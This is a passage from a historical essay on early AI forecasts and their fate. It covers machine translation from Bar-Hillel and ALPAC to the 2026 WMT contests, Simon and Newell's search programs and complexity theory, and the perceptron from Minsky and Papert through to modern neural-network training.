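The committee printed samples of four systems' translations of the same article about space biology. One system listed every possible meaning, separated by slashes, and left the choice to the reader. Another translated the Russian for guinea pigs, literally "little sea pigs", as "maritime piglets". A third produced "cages of different fabrics" instead of "cells of different tissues". These are easier cases than Bar-Hillel's, since a biology glossary would have corrected them, but the systems of the time still got them wrong.

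ALPAC also noted that the sentences from the 1954 demonstration were more readable than anything in the samples from ten years later. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, objects that the comparison is unfair because the later systems worked on unprepared text, while the 1954 program was built around a fixed set of sentences. He is right, but for the same reason the demonstration had given the public almost no evidence of how a general system would perform. Pierce drew the same lesson when he wrote that small-scale experiments had "proved seriously deceptive".

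Much of the case against further funding was economic. The government had more translators than it needed, and one agency used about 300 of its 4,000 contractors in an average month. The committee recommended aids for human translators, and Pierce proposed spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics. The committee thought machine translation was very unlikely to succeed quickly, but did not claim it was impossible.

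According to Hutchins, the ALPAC report ended substantial US funding for about twenty years and left the public convinced that machine translation was hopeless. But the decline had begun before the report. Georgetown had received no funding since 1963, and the projects at Harvard and two other universities had also ended. Work at the University of Texas continued until 1975. ALPAC's often repeated figure of $20 million for ten years of research is probably too high. Hutchins thinks $12 million to $13 million is closer, because some of the money went to computer equipment and to work that had little to do with translation.

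### How machines acquired the knowledge

Bar-Hillel's skepticism about giving translation programs an encyclopedia has held up well. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. His staff entered millions of statements over several decades, but translation systems never depended on them.

Machine translation eventually worked by statistical methods. Bar-Hillel had criticised the "overestimation of statistics" in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), the survey whose appendix contains his demonstration. Around 1990, researchers at IBM used the English and French records of the Canadian parliament to estimate how likely one word was to translate another. Their program needed no hand-written grammar, but it used little beyond short stretches of text, so it would not have helped much with the ambiguity of "pen".

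Neural networks replaced such programs in the 2010s, and large language models later took over much of the translation work. Developers train a language model by having it predict the next token in a very large amount of text and adjusting its parameters when the prediction is poor. That text often mentions children and toys in playpens, but almost never boxes inside writing pens, so the adjustments make the model more likely to produce continuations and translations that fit the playpen. Nobody has to enter the size of a pen, because the text reflects its writers' knowledge of how big pens are.

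So the second step of the argument survives. As Bar-Hillel said, the story about John does not contain the information the translator needs, but trillions of words of other text do. The third step failed because he assumed that someone would have to write the knowledge into the machine. No one in 1960 could have tried having a machine learn it from text instead. The magnetic drums that stored the dictionary in the 1954 demonstration could hold about 37 kilobytes.

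There is direct evidence that language models can resolve this kind of ambiguity. In 2012 Hector Levesque and two colleagues proposed a test using sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". A reader has to work out what "it" refers to. So does a translator choosing a French pronoun, because the word for "trophy" is masculine and the word for "suitcase" is feminine. As in Bar-Hillel's pen example, the answer depends on knowing what fits inside what. By 2019 the best language models were right about 90% of the time, although some of the answers could be guessed from word associations.

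### Machine translation in 2025 and 2026

The main public comparison of translation systems is the annual contest of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports that the organisers chose more complex source texts, gave the systems whole documents instead of single sentences, and had professional annotators mark the errors.

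Some entrants now rely entirely on general-purpose language models. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Amsterdam entry that covered all 23 of the contest's translation directions. In this procedure, which is fully automatic in Bar-Hillel's sense, a model writes a translation and then several refinements of it, and language models compare the candidates in pairs and vote for the best.

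How good machine translation seems depends on what it is compared with. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) report in *Last Translation Benchmark* that standard tests are close to saturation, and that some researchers claim parity with lay human translators for widely used languages. Bar-Hillel used a higher standard, a *qualified* translator. The public still considers machine translation unreliable, perhaps because a single serious error is enough to destroy a reader's trust.

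Zouhar and colleagues print a passage from the 2026 contest that shows how world knowledge affects translation. In it, someone says that "he" was enthusiastic today and "travelling beautifully". The passage never mentions a horse, but the human translator evidently took "he" to be one and chose the Czech verb for galloping. Google Translate used the verb for making a journey. Two large language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote that he ran beautifully, which is close to the human translation.

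The same models failed on a shorter sentence: "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Czech has different words for male and female nurses, and a reader who knows that men compete in men's races will choose the male one. Google Translate, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol all chose the female word. Bar-Hillel attributed this kind of failure to machines' lack of knowledge about the world, but that explanation no longer fits. A current language model would almost certainly answer correctly if asked whether the holders of a men's record are men. The models did not apply that knowledge here, probably because the usual translation of "nurse" is feminine.

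The benchmark contains 3,456 such examples in 109 languages. Contributors had to find texts on which at least eight of ten automatic translations failed and a human translation succeeded. The collection therefore shows that hard sentences still exist. It can't be used to estimate how common they are, because the examples were selected for difficulty, and Bar-Hillel could not say how common they were either. Zouhar and colleagues state that the benchmark does not measure the quality a typical user gets.

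### The deadline and the feasibility claim

Dostert's deadline passed in 1959 without useful automatic translation, even in the technical fields where he had expected it first. A Microsoft team claimed to match human translators on Chinese news only in 2018, and other researchers disputed the claim. For anyone planning a budget in 1960, Bar-Hillel was a much better guide than Dostert.

Bar-Hillel was wrong about feasibility, or at least about the reason for the limit. He expected a few percent of the work to remain "beyond the reach of every conceivable effort". The best systems still mistranslate some sentences, and experts can reasonably disagree about whether machines have reached the level of a qualified translator. But systems now correctly translate many sentences that depend on unstated facts about the world, and his argument gives no reason why the rest should stay out of reach.

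When ALPAC asked for his opinion, Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at MIT, agreed that machine translation was useless at the time without human editing. He had also written that machines would translate adequately only when they could "understand" the text, and that this would be very difficult. Even so, he was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, though he thought it "anybody's guess" how soon researchers would acquire the knowledge it required.

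## Early problem-solving programs and the growth of search

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Simon, an economist and political scientist, had written some of the first AI programs with Allen Newell of the RAND Corporation. By 1965 he was forecasting that machines would be able to do any human work by 1985, which is AGI in the fullest sense. Both deadlines passed unmet, as had the 1954 deadline for machine translation. In the early 1970s theorists proved results about the difficulty of search that seemed to explain these failures, but computers have since solved many of those problems.

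### Forecasts from 1957 to 1970

In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, the printed version of a lecture, Simon and Newell (1958) made four predictions for the next ten years. The best known was that a computer would hold the world chess title, provided that the rules allowed it to compete. They also predicted that a computer would discover and prove "an important new mathematical theorem", that a computer would write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them.

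Simon had some grounds for confidence. In 1956 the Logic Theorist, a program he wrote with Newell and the programmer Cliff Shaw, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, the standard work on the logical foundations of mathematics. He told his audience that machines that think, learn and create already existed. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, psychologists and mathematicians criticised the speech heavily. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a chess player who had read about Newell and Simon's chess program and laughed at the forecast because he "knew too much about chess".

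The lecture also forecast AGI, though without a date. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints a passage in which Simon and Newell expected the range of problems machines could handle to become, in "a visible future", "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon predicted that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work" that a man can do, as quoted in AGIRecord's *simon-1965*, an entry in an online collection of failed forecasts. This goes beyond most current definitions of AGI because it includes manual work. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in a textbook that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". He did not define either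 phrase. AGIRecord's *minsky-1967* takes a generation to be thirty years, which makes the deadline 1997.

Darrach (1970) reported a much shorter forecast in *Life* magazine, quoting Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him.

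### How the General Problem Solver worked

Newell, Shaw and Simon began the General Problem Solver (GPS) in the year of the lecture. They wanted one program that could handle many kinds of problem, and they based it on means-ends analysis. The program compares the current state with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks for an operation that tends to remove differences of that sort. If it cannot yet apply the operation, making the operation applicable becomes a new goal, which the program works on in the same way.

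Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, illustrates this with a small exercise in logic. GPS has to turn "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R", using a fixed set of rules. *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* prints part of a trace of the same exercise. In outline, the program proceeds as follows:

1. It finds R on the wrong side of the "and". A table lists which rules change the order of parts, and the program applies one of them to get "if not P then Q, and R".
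2. The parts after the "and" now match. The parts before it differ, because one uses "if" and the other uses "or". The program tries a rule from the table, finds that applying it would be no easier than the goal it already has, and abandons it. Another rule turns "if not P then Q" into "P or Q".
3. P and Q are in the wrong order, so the program swaps them and reaches the target.

If ten rules apply at every step, there are 1,000 possible sequences of three steps and ten billion of ten steps. GPS avoided nearly all of them by using the table to try only the rules relevant to a difference.

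But for each kind of task, a programmer had to tell GPS which differences mattered and which rules removed them. Newell's 1963 version had finished sets of this information for two tasks, logic and a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals cross a river in a boat for two. Cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on either bank. Only 16 positions can arise in this puzzle, so even a program with no guidance could search them all. By 1969 George Ernst and Newell had extended GPS to eleven kinds of task, but these were still small.

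Memory was also scarce. GPS soon outgrew its first computer, which held 4,096 words of data, and moved to machines with about 32,000. According to Newell, roughly half of that was working space, and each goal took 100 to 150 words. Main memory could therefore hold at most about 160 goals.

John McCarthy, another founder of the field, wrote about the forecasts in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He thought that the inventors of GPS had published predictions with dates because they believed any problem-solving ability could be fitted into their scheme. If they had been right about the scheme, he wrote, the goals might have been achieved.

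### The arithmetic of chess

Chess shows how quickly a search can outgrow a computer. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, and a typical game lasts about 80 half-moves, where a half-move is one player's turn. The number of possible lines of play is therefore about

35⁸⁰ ≈ 10¹²³

A machine that examined a billion lines a second would need about 10¹⁰⁷ years.

Programs can use alpha-beta pruning to skip many of these lines without risk of error. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level at worst. It then considers a second move and finds that the opponent could reply by capturing its queen for nothing. It can drop the second move at once, because the opponent's other replies cannot make that move better for the program. Chess Programming Wiki credits the method to Newell and Simon, and independently to McCarthy, Arthur Samuel and Alexander Brudno.

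The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves. If it always examines the best move first, a search of bᵈ lines shrinks to about 2 × bᵈᐟ², where b is the number of moves in each position and d is the number of half-moves. For a whole game, the number of lines falls from 10¹²³ to about 10⁶², which is still too many to search. For six half-moves, it falls from 1.8 billion to about 86,000. Because the exponent is halved, in the best case a program can look roughly twice as far ahead with the same effort.

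Faster hardware extends search only slightly. Without pruning, a computer a thousand times faster can look only about two half-moves further ahead, or about four with perfect pruning.

Newell, Shaw and Simon knew these numbers, and their 1958 paper on chess programs cites an estimate of 10¹²⁰ continuations. They expected heuristics, or rules of thumb that usually pick out promising moves, to make most of the search unnecessary, as experience does for a human master. This was reasonable, but they had little evidence that good enough heuristics would arrive within ten years. In 1968 the strongest programs were still well below master level, according to AGIRecord's *simon-newell-1958*.

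### What Cook, Karp and Bylander proved

The chess calculation applies only to programs that search through lines of play, and a better method might have avoided the rapid growth in computation. In 1971 Stephen Cook gave strong evidence that, for a large family of problems, no method avoids such growth in every case.

Cook studied the satisfiability problem, or SAT. The input is a formula made of true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of values makes the whole formula true. For example, "P or Q, and not P" is true when P is false and Q is true, so it is satisfiable. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible combinations of values, but SAT is in NP because checking any one of them is quick.

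Cook proved that every other problem in NP reduces to SAT. Each such problem has a fast procedure for checking proposed solutions, and Cook showed how to describe a run of that procedure as a formula. Some variables record what is in each square of the machine's memory at each step, and the clauses require every step to follow from the previous one and the last step to accept. The formula is satisfiable exactly when the procedure would accept some proposed solution. SAT is therefore NP-hard as well as in NP. Such problems are called NP-complete, and SAT was the first known example. Leonid Levin found similar results independently in the Soviet Union.

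Karp's 1972 paper extended the list to 21 problems, including packing, scheduling and finding round trips on a map. Researchers had been looking separately for fast exact methods for these problems. Karp's reductions showed that either all of them have such a method or none does.

Tom Bylander's later result, published in full in 1994, came closer to what GPS did. It concerns planning in STRIPS, a descendant of GPS that planned the actions of Shakey, the robot in Darrach's article. In STRIPS, each action has conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that hold afterwards. Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan reaches a given goal is PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. That class contains all of NP and probably much more. Part of the difficulty is that even the shortest plan can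 be extremely long. For example, the Tower of Hanoi with 30 discs takes over a billion moves. Bylander also found that planning stays hard unless the actions are severely restricted.

These results don't apply to the chess forecast, because they describe how difficulty grows with the size of the input, and a chessboard always has 64 squares. They are more relevant to the hope behind GPS that one general method would solve every kind of problem, because they make it very unlikely that any such method is both exact and always fast. People don't have such a method either, so the results were never a strong objection to a machine that does what people do.

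### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI grants and wanted an outsider's opinion. Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, gave one after two months of reading and discussion. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), he identified the general cause of the field's disappointments as a "failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion", meaning the explosive growth in the number of ways to combine the items in a knowledge base as the base gets larger.

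Lighthill found the combinatorial explosion almost everywhere. In theorem proving, he wrote, it quickly cancelled out any gain from faster computers. In speech recognition, it seemed to limit learning programs to tiny vocabularies such as the ten digits. Terry Winograd had recently written a program that could converse about coloured blocks on a table, but Lighthill expected the explosion to prevent its extension to a much wider subject. He concluded that a general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever".

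Lighthill finished writing in July 1972, only months after Karp's paper appeared, and cited neither Karp nor Cook. He also did not calculate how fast any of these searches grew. He argued from the record of the previous 25 years, in which programs had succeeded only when programmers built in a great deal of human knowledge about the task.

McCarthy objected that AI researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" normally means a device for reducing it. He conceded that some had briefly been too optimistic about general heuristics for theorem proving. His reply is a better defence of the researchers' understanding than of their forecasts, because Simon and Newell understood the explosion well and still misjudged how soon they could control it.

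Lighthill's expectations had mixed success. He reported a general view that systems able to learn from a large knowledge base would not arrive in the twentieth century, and they did not. But he called handwriting recognition "completely out of reach", and by the late 1990s neural networks were reading handwritten cheques for American banks and commercial dictation programs were recognising tens of thousands of words. He assumed that methods that failed on larger problems in 1972 would keep failing, and he gave little weight to the chance that different methods would succeed.

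The report damaged British confidence in AI for almost a decade. Theory had little to do with this, and it had not overturned the forecasts for chess and mathematics either, whose deadline had passed in 1967, four years before Cook's paper. Cook and Karp helped explain why progress on general methods had been so slow, but only after this was already plain. Simon's 1985 deadline had not yet passed, but their theorems gave no date by which a machine could or could not do human work.

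### How computers got round the explosion

SAT is NP-complete, but engineers now solve very large instances of it every day. For example, to check whether a circuit can ever give a wrong output, chip designers write the question as a formula and pass it to a program called a SAT solver. Some of these formulas have millions of variables.

A modern solver guesses a value for one variable and then works out the other values that the guess forces. When it reaches a contradiction, it traces which guesses were responsible, adds a clause that forbids that combination, then backs up and continues. One contradiction can save the solver from checking a vast number of combinations. João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced this form of learning in 1996.

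The method works on formulas from real engineering problems because most of their variables interact with only a few others, and fixing the values of a small number can make the rest easy to solve. In 2003, Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman studied such sets of key variables, which they called backdoors. In one logistics problem with 6,783 variables, they found a backdoor of 12. Twelve variables have only 4,096 combinations of values, compared with 2⁶⁷⁸³ for the whole formula.

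Solvers can still fail on much smaller formulas. One example, with just 420 variables, encodes the obviously false claim that 21 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only 20 holes. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that with the kind of reasoning basic solvers use, the number of steps needed to solve such formulas grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. The worst cases predicted by theory therefore do exist, but circuit designers rarely encounter them.

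Planning became more manageable when researchers limited the length of the plans they looked for. Henry Kautz and Selman showed in the 1990s that a SAT solver can be used to check whether there is a plan of at most, say, 30 steps. The limit rules out the enormous plans that make Bylander's problem so hard, and few people need plans that long.

Chess programmers gave up exact solutions and wrote programs that search to a limited depth, then score each position with a formula that weighs pieces, king safety and so on. The score only approximates the position's true value, but a program needs only to play better than its opponents to become champion. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, almost 30 years after Simon and Newell's deadline. It could examine up to about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. By the formulas above, that is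 enough to look about seven half-moves ahead without pruning and about 13 with perfect pruning. Deep Blue typically searched around 12 half-moves ahead, and further along the most forcing lines.

In 1983 a chess machine called Belle reached master level mainly through fast search, which McCarthy had not expected. He thought master-level play would need more than better tree search, because a program would have to recognise patterns and represent "chess ideas". He had also bet £250 on faster progress, and lost in 1978 when the Scottish master David Levy beat that year's best program. The computer proof of the Robbins conjecture in 1996 was arguably the first to clearly meet the theorem forecast, also about 30 years late.

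Neither success gave much support to Simon's 1965 forecast. Deep Blue could only play chess, and its designers had worked with grandmasters to tune its scoring formula. Lighthill's observation that programs succeeded only with a great deal of built-in human knowledge still described Deep Blue well.

### Studies of past predictions

Because Simon and Minsky are such familiar examples, they may give a misleading picture of AI forecasting as a whole. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined a database of 257 predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. They reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

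The forecast dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. The most common forecast was that AI would arrive 16 to 25 years after the prediction, a range chosen in 21 of 62 "expert" forecasts and 13 of 33 "non-expert" ones. The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying, and found little support for it. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

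Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were no better than anyone else's, but this was based on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the database had no column for expertise. They had apparently used one that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than, for example, a model. Some people, including Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

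Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by occupation. Researchers working specifically on AGI chose a date 10 to 25 years ahead 54% of the time, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. People who work on AGI tend to expect it sooner. They may know more about it, or people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it.

The sample cannot show how accurate any of these groups is, because nobody had built AGI by 2012. Every forecast whose date had passed was therefore wrong, and the remaining 80 were still open. The sample is better evidence that forecasters tend to choose dates about two decades away, far enough ahead that they may never have to answer for a mistake. Simon's forecast for 1985 fits that pattern, but today's forecasts for 2027 and 2028 do not.

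## The perceptron and the proofs about what it cannot compute

While Newell and Simon were writing rules for a computer to follow, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was designing a machine that would learn from examples, which he called the perceptron. The US Navy paid for the work and presented the machine to the press in July 1958 with extraordinary forecasts. Theorists later published two kinds of proof that seemed to count against the approach. The first, from 1969, showed that perceptrons of a certain kind cannot compute some simple functions. The second, from 1988, showed that training even a three-unit network is NP-complete. Both are correct, but engineers now train networks with many billions of parameters that do much of what the Navy promised.

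### The claims of 1958

The best-known forecast appeared in the *New York Times* the day after the press conference. According to *The machine that learned too early* (2026), the newspaper reported that the Navy expected a machine that would "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Rosenblatt himself said that people could, in principle, build brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line and were conscious. Retellings often omit "in principle", as Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* does. In the demonstration, an IBM 704 simulating a perceptron learned only to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right, after about fifty trials.

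Rosenblatt made large claims in his own writing too. In his laboratory's magazine that summer, he announced a machine that would perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control" (Rosenblatt, 1958). He thought it could in principle read handwriting and respond to spoken commands. He considered speech translation a stage beyond what then seemed attainable, and automatic pilots and robot space explorers more distant still. He was much more careful about dates, expecting no practical applications in the immediate future and leaving open whether the next stage would take two years or ten.

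Three years later, Rosenblatt (1961), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, compared the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and cited an Oklahoma headline about a Frankenstein monster. He insisted that a perceptron was primarily a model of the brain and only secondarily an invention. But he also withdrew part of his own earlier claims. He now reported that simple perceptrons formed useful categories on their own only under exceptional conditions, and otherwise needed a trainer who already knew the right answers.

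### How a perceptron learns

A simple perceptron has three layers. The first is a set of sensors that register an image. The Mark I, the machine Rosenblatt's group built, had 400 sensors, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*. The second layer consists of association units, each of which adds up the signals from some of the sensors and switches on if the sum reaches a threshold. The third is an output unit, which multiplies the signal from each active association unit by a number called its weight and adds up the results. It outputs +1 if the total is above zero and −1 if it is below zero. The connections from the sensors stay fixed, and only the weights change.

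The trainer shows the perceptron one example at a time. If the answer is right, the weights stay the same. If the perceptron answers −1 and should have answered +1, the training rule adds 1 to the weight of every active association unit. If it makes the opposite mistake, the rule subtracts 1 from each of those weights. The Mark I learned to tell the letter X from the letter E this way after 20 examples.

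According to Rosenblatt's convergence theorem, if some set of weights classifies every example correctly, this rule will find such a set after a finite number of corrections. The theorem holds for any starting weights, as long as every example keeps reappearing. Novikoff (1963), in *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*, recalls that the early proofs were unclear enough for reasonable people to doubt the result, and gives a very short proof. It compares two rates of growth and is simplest when all the weights start at zero.

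Think of the weights as an arrow in a space with one dimension per weight. Each correction moves the tip of the arrow at least some fixed distance γ in the direction of a perfect set of weights, so after k corrections the arrow is at least kγ long. But the rule corrects only when the current weights are wrong, and such a correction never points the same way as the arrow. The arrow's squared length therefore grows by at most R² each time, where R is the length of the longest correction. After k corrections the arrow is at most R√k long. Both can be true only if

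kγ ≤ R√k, and so k ≤ (R/γ)²

If R is ten times γ, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes before it gets everything right. The theorem applies only when a perfect set of weights exists.

### Exclusive-or in four inequalities

The exclusive-or of two inputs is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that a single unit computes it, with weights w₁ and w₂, and answers 1 when its total is above a threshold t. Four conditions must then hold:

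- Both inputs are 0 and the answer is 0, so 0 ≤ t.
- Only the first input is 1 and the answer is 1, so w₁ > t.
- Only the second input is 1 and the answer is 1, so w₂ > t.
- Both inputs are 1 and the answer is 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

To compute exclusive-or, a unit that outputs 1 only when its weighted sum exceeds a threshold t must satisfy four conditions: 0 ≤ t, w₁ > t, w₂ > t, and w₁ + w₂ ≤ t. Adding the middle two gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t, while adding the other two gives w₁ + w₂ ≤ 2t. No numbers satisfy both, so no single unit computes exclusive-or.

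This did not surprise Rosenblatt, who in 1961 left it to his readers to check that sensors wired straight to the output unit cannot produce every classification. Adding association units between the sensors and the output removes this limit. For exclusive-or, it is enough to give the two inputs weights of 1, set the threshold to ½, and add one unit with a weight of −2 that switches on only when both inputs are 1. Rosenblatt also proved that for any way of sorting black-and-white images into two classes, some perceptron can do it. His proof gives every possible image its own association unit. For 400 sensors that means 2⁴⁰⁰ units, or about 10¹²⁰, and he called the construction uneconomical.

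### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert asked what a perceptron can do if no association unit is connected to the whole image. In *Perceptrons* (1969), they allowed any number of association units and let each compute any fixed function of its input points. They defined the order of a task as the smallest k for which a perceptron can do the task with each unit connected to at most k points.

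Minsky and Papert proved a result about parity, which generalises exclusive-or. The task is to say whether the number of lit points in an image is odd. For an image of n points, the task has order n, meaning that at least one unit must take input from every point. To prove this, they averaged the perceptron's total over all rearrangements of the points, which leave the right answer unchanged. If no unit takes input from more than k points, the average is a polynomial of degree at most k in the number of lit points. The right answer changes each time that number goes up by one, so the polynomial must cross the threshold n times between 0 and n. A polynomial of degree k can cross it at most k times, so k is at least n.

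The other famous result concerns connectedness, which means deciding whether a figure is all in one piece. Minsky and Papert proved that no fixed order is enough as the image gets larger. They also proved that a perceptron cannot decide connectedness if each unit takes input from only a small patch, however many units there are. The four inequalities are enough to prove this second result, using figures made of three long parallel lines, one above another, with a short link at each end from the middle line to either the top or the bottom line. The figure is in one piece if the links go to different lines, and in two pieces if they go to the same line, because the remaining line is loose. The right answer is therefore the exclusive-or of what happens at the two ends. No unit takes input from both ends, so the total is a contribution from the left end, plus one from the right, plus a constant,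 and adding the inequalities in pairs gives the same contradiction as before.

These theorems cover networks with one layer of association units feeding a single output unit, where each association unit computes a fixed feature from a limited set of sensors. They hold for any learning rule, because no set of weights gives the right output. They do not cover association units connected to every sensor. With 400 sensors, for example, 400 such units can compute parity: the first switches on when at least one sensor is lit, the second when at least two are, and so on, and the output unit alternately adds and subtracts their signals. The theorems also do not cover networks with more layers, which can compute parity even if each unit has only two inputs, by combining the sensor signals in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on.

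### Whether the book ended the research

Minsky and Papert had no theorem to support their doubts about neural networks with more layers. They reported an "intuitive judgment" that the extension was "sterile", and said that confirming or rejecting this judgment was an important research problem. This is much weaker than the usual story, in which they killed neural-network research for fifteen years by proving that it could not work. The convergence theorem covers only one layer of adjustable weights, and nobody then had a comparable result, or even a reliable method, for training several.

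That gap was already hurting the field before 1969. Olazaran (1993), in *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy*, calls the training of multilayer networks a "reverse salient", the part of an advancing front that lags and holds back the rest. Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* quotes the same explanation for the decline. By the late 1960s, Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had largely moved to adaptive filters for signals, and a group at the Stanford Research Institute had moved to the robot Shakey.

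Funding also mattered, because the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) was putting far more into symbolic AI, the rule-based approach of Newell, Simon and Minsky, than the Navy could give Rosenblatt. According to kube-dojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*, Olazaran quotes Marvin Denicoff, the Navy official in charge, on the size of the difference. Olazaran argues in a 1996 article that *Perceptrons* came to be read as a fatal proof because symbolic AI was on the rise and its supporters needed to justify it as the right approach. Papert (1988) mocked the story as a fairy tale in which two sister sciences compete for a rich lord's funds.

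Minsky and Papert circulated their results for several years before publishing the book, so the results could have turned researchers away from neural networks before 1969. But the theorems cannot have been a sufficient reason to drop multilayer networks, because they are not about multilayer networks. It seems more likely that they gave a mathematical justification to people who were already leaving the field and gave others a reason not to enter it.

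### Backpropagation and universal approximation

On-off units are hard to train in layers. A slight change to a weight in an early layer usually does not change the output, so the trainer cannot tell which way to adjust it. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method for training units whose output rises smoothly as their total input rises. It runs an example through the network and measures the error in the output. It then works backwards, layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much a small change in each weight would change the error. It moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then goes on to the next example. Paul Werbos had worked out much of this in a 1974 thesis that few people noticed.

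Rumelhart and his colleagues used backpropagation to teach networks exclusive-or, and parity for small numbers of inputs. Minsky and Papert had wondered in 1969 whether someone would find "some powerful convergence theorem" for multilayer networks. Backpropagation had no such theorem and can settle on weights that are not the best available, but engineers used it because the weights were usually good enough. In the 1988 expanded edition of their book, Minsky and Papert objected that success on small problems did not show that the method would work on large ones. This was a fair objection at the time, though Yann LeCun soon used the method to train a network that read handwritten ZIP codes.

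In 1989 several mathematicians, among them George Cybenko and a team led by Kurt Hornik, proved that such networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. A network with a single hidden layer (a layer between the inputs and the output) can stay within any margin of error above zero across the whole range, if it has enough units. With one input, it is easy to see why. A smooth unit produces an S-shaped curve, and subtracting a shifted copy of the curve leaves a bump. A network can approximate any continuous curve by adding up enough narrow bumps of the right heights.

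These universal approximation theorems refuted the idea that neural networks as a class cannot compute exclusive-or or parity. But they give no method for finding the weights, and the number of units they require may be enormous, as it was in Rosenblatt's 1961 construction.

### Why training three units is NP-complete

Backpropagation was slow on the computers of the 1980s, and researchers wondered whether a better algorithm existed. *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (Blum and Rivest, 1988) gave a discouraging answer for a network with n on-off inputs, two hidden threshold units and one output unit. The problem is to decide whether any weights and thresholds make the network classify every example in a given list correctly. This is NP-complete for the three-unit network, although linear programming, a standard method, solves it in polynomial time for a single unit.

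They reduced a known hard problem to it. In set splitting, one has a number of items and a list of groups of them, and must put every item into one of two boxes so that no group ends up entirely in one box. The reduction turns this into training examples:

1. Each item becomes an input of the network.
2. The example with all inputs off has the label "plus".
3. For each item, the example with only that input on has the label "minus".
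4. For each group, the example with exactly its members' inputs on has the label "plus".

Each hidden unit draws a flat boundary through the space of inputs. Suppose the "plus" examples are those that neither boundary cuts off from the all-off example. Each example with only one item on must then be cut off by one boundary or the other, which determines the item's box. If a whole group were in the first box, the first boundary would cut off each member's example, and because the members' weights add up, it would also cut off the example with all of them on. But that example is a "plus", so no group can be entirely in one box. Weights that fit the examples therefore give a valid split, and the converse holds by a similar argument. Six further examples, using three extra inputs, rule out the other ways the output unit could combine the two boundaries.

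Stephen Judd had shown a year earlier that for some networks the problem stays NP-complete even if the network only has to get two thirds of the examples right. His networks were irregular and grew with the number of inputs, which left open the possibility that simple networks would be easier. Blum and Rivest showed that the problem can be NP-complete for simple networks too.

Using smooth units does not always make training easy either. DasGupta (1994) notes that the training problem becomes trivial for some smooth units, but proves it NP-complete for a network with a piecewise-linear unit. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) lists hardness proofs for smooth units and even for a single ReLU, a common unit in modern networks that outputs its total if that is positive and zero otherwise. The class ∃ℝ in the title is at least as hard as NP. Froese and Hertrich (2023) show in *Training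 Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* that two-layer ReLU networks are hard to train even when the data have only two dimensions.

### Why large networks train anyway

According to *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (2018), such worst-case results helped put deep networks out of favour by the late 1990s, as did the networks' limited practical success. Nobody had found an error in the proofs by 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained a network with 60 million parameters by backpropagation and won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

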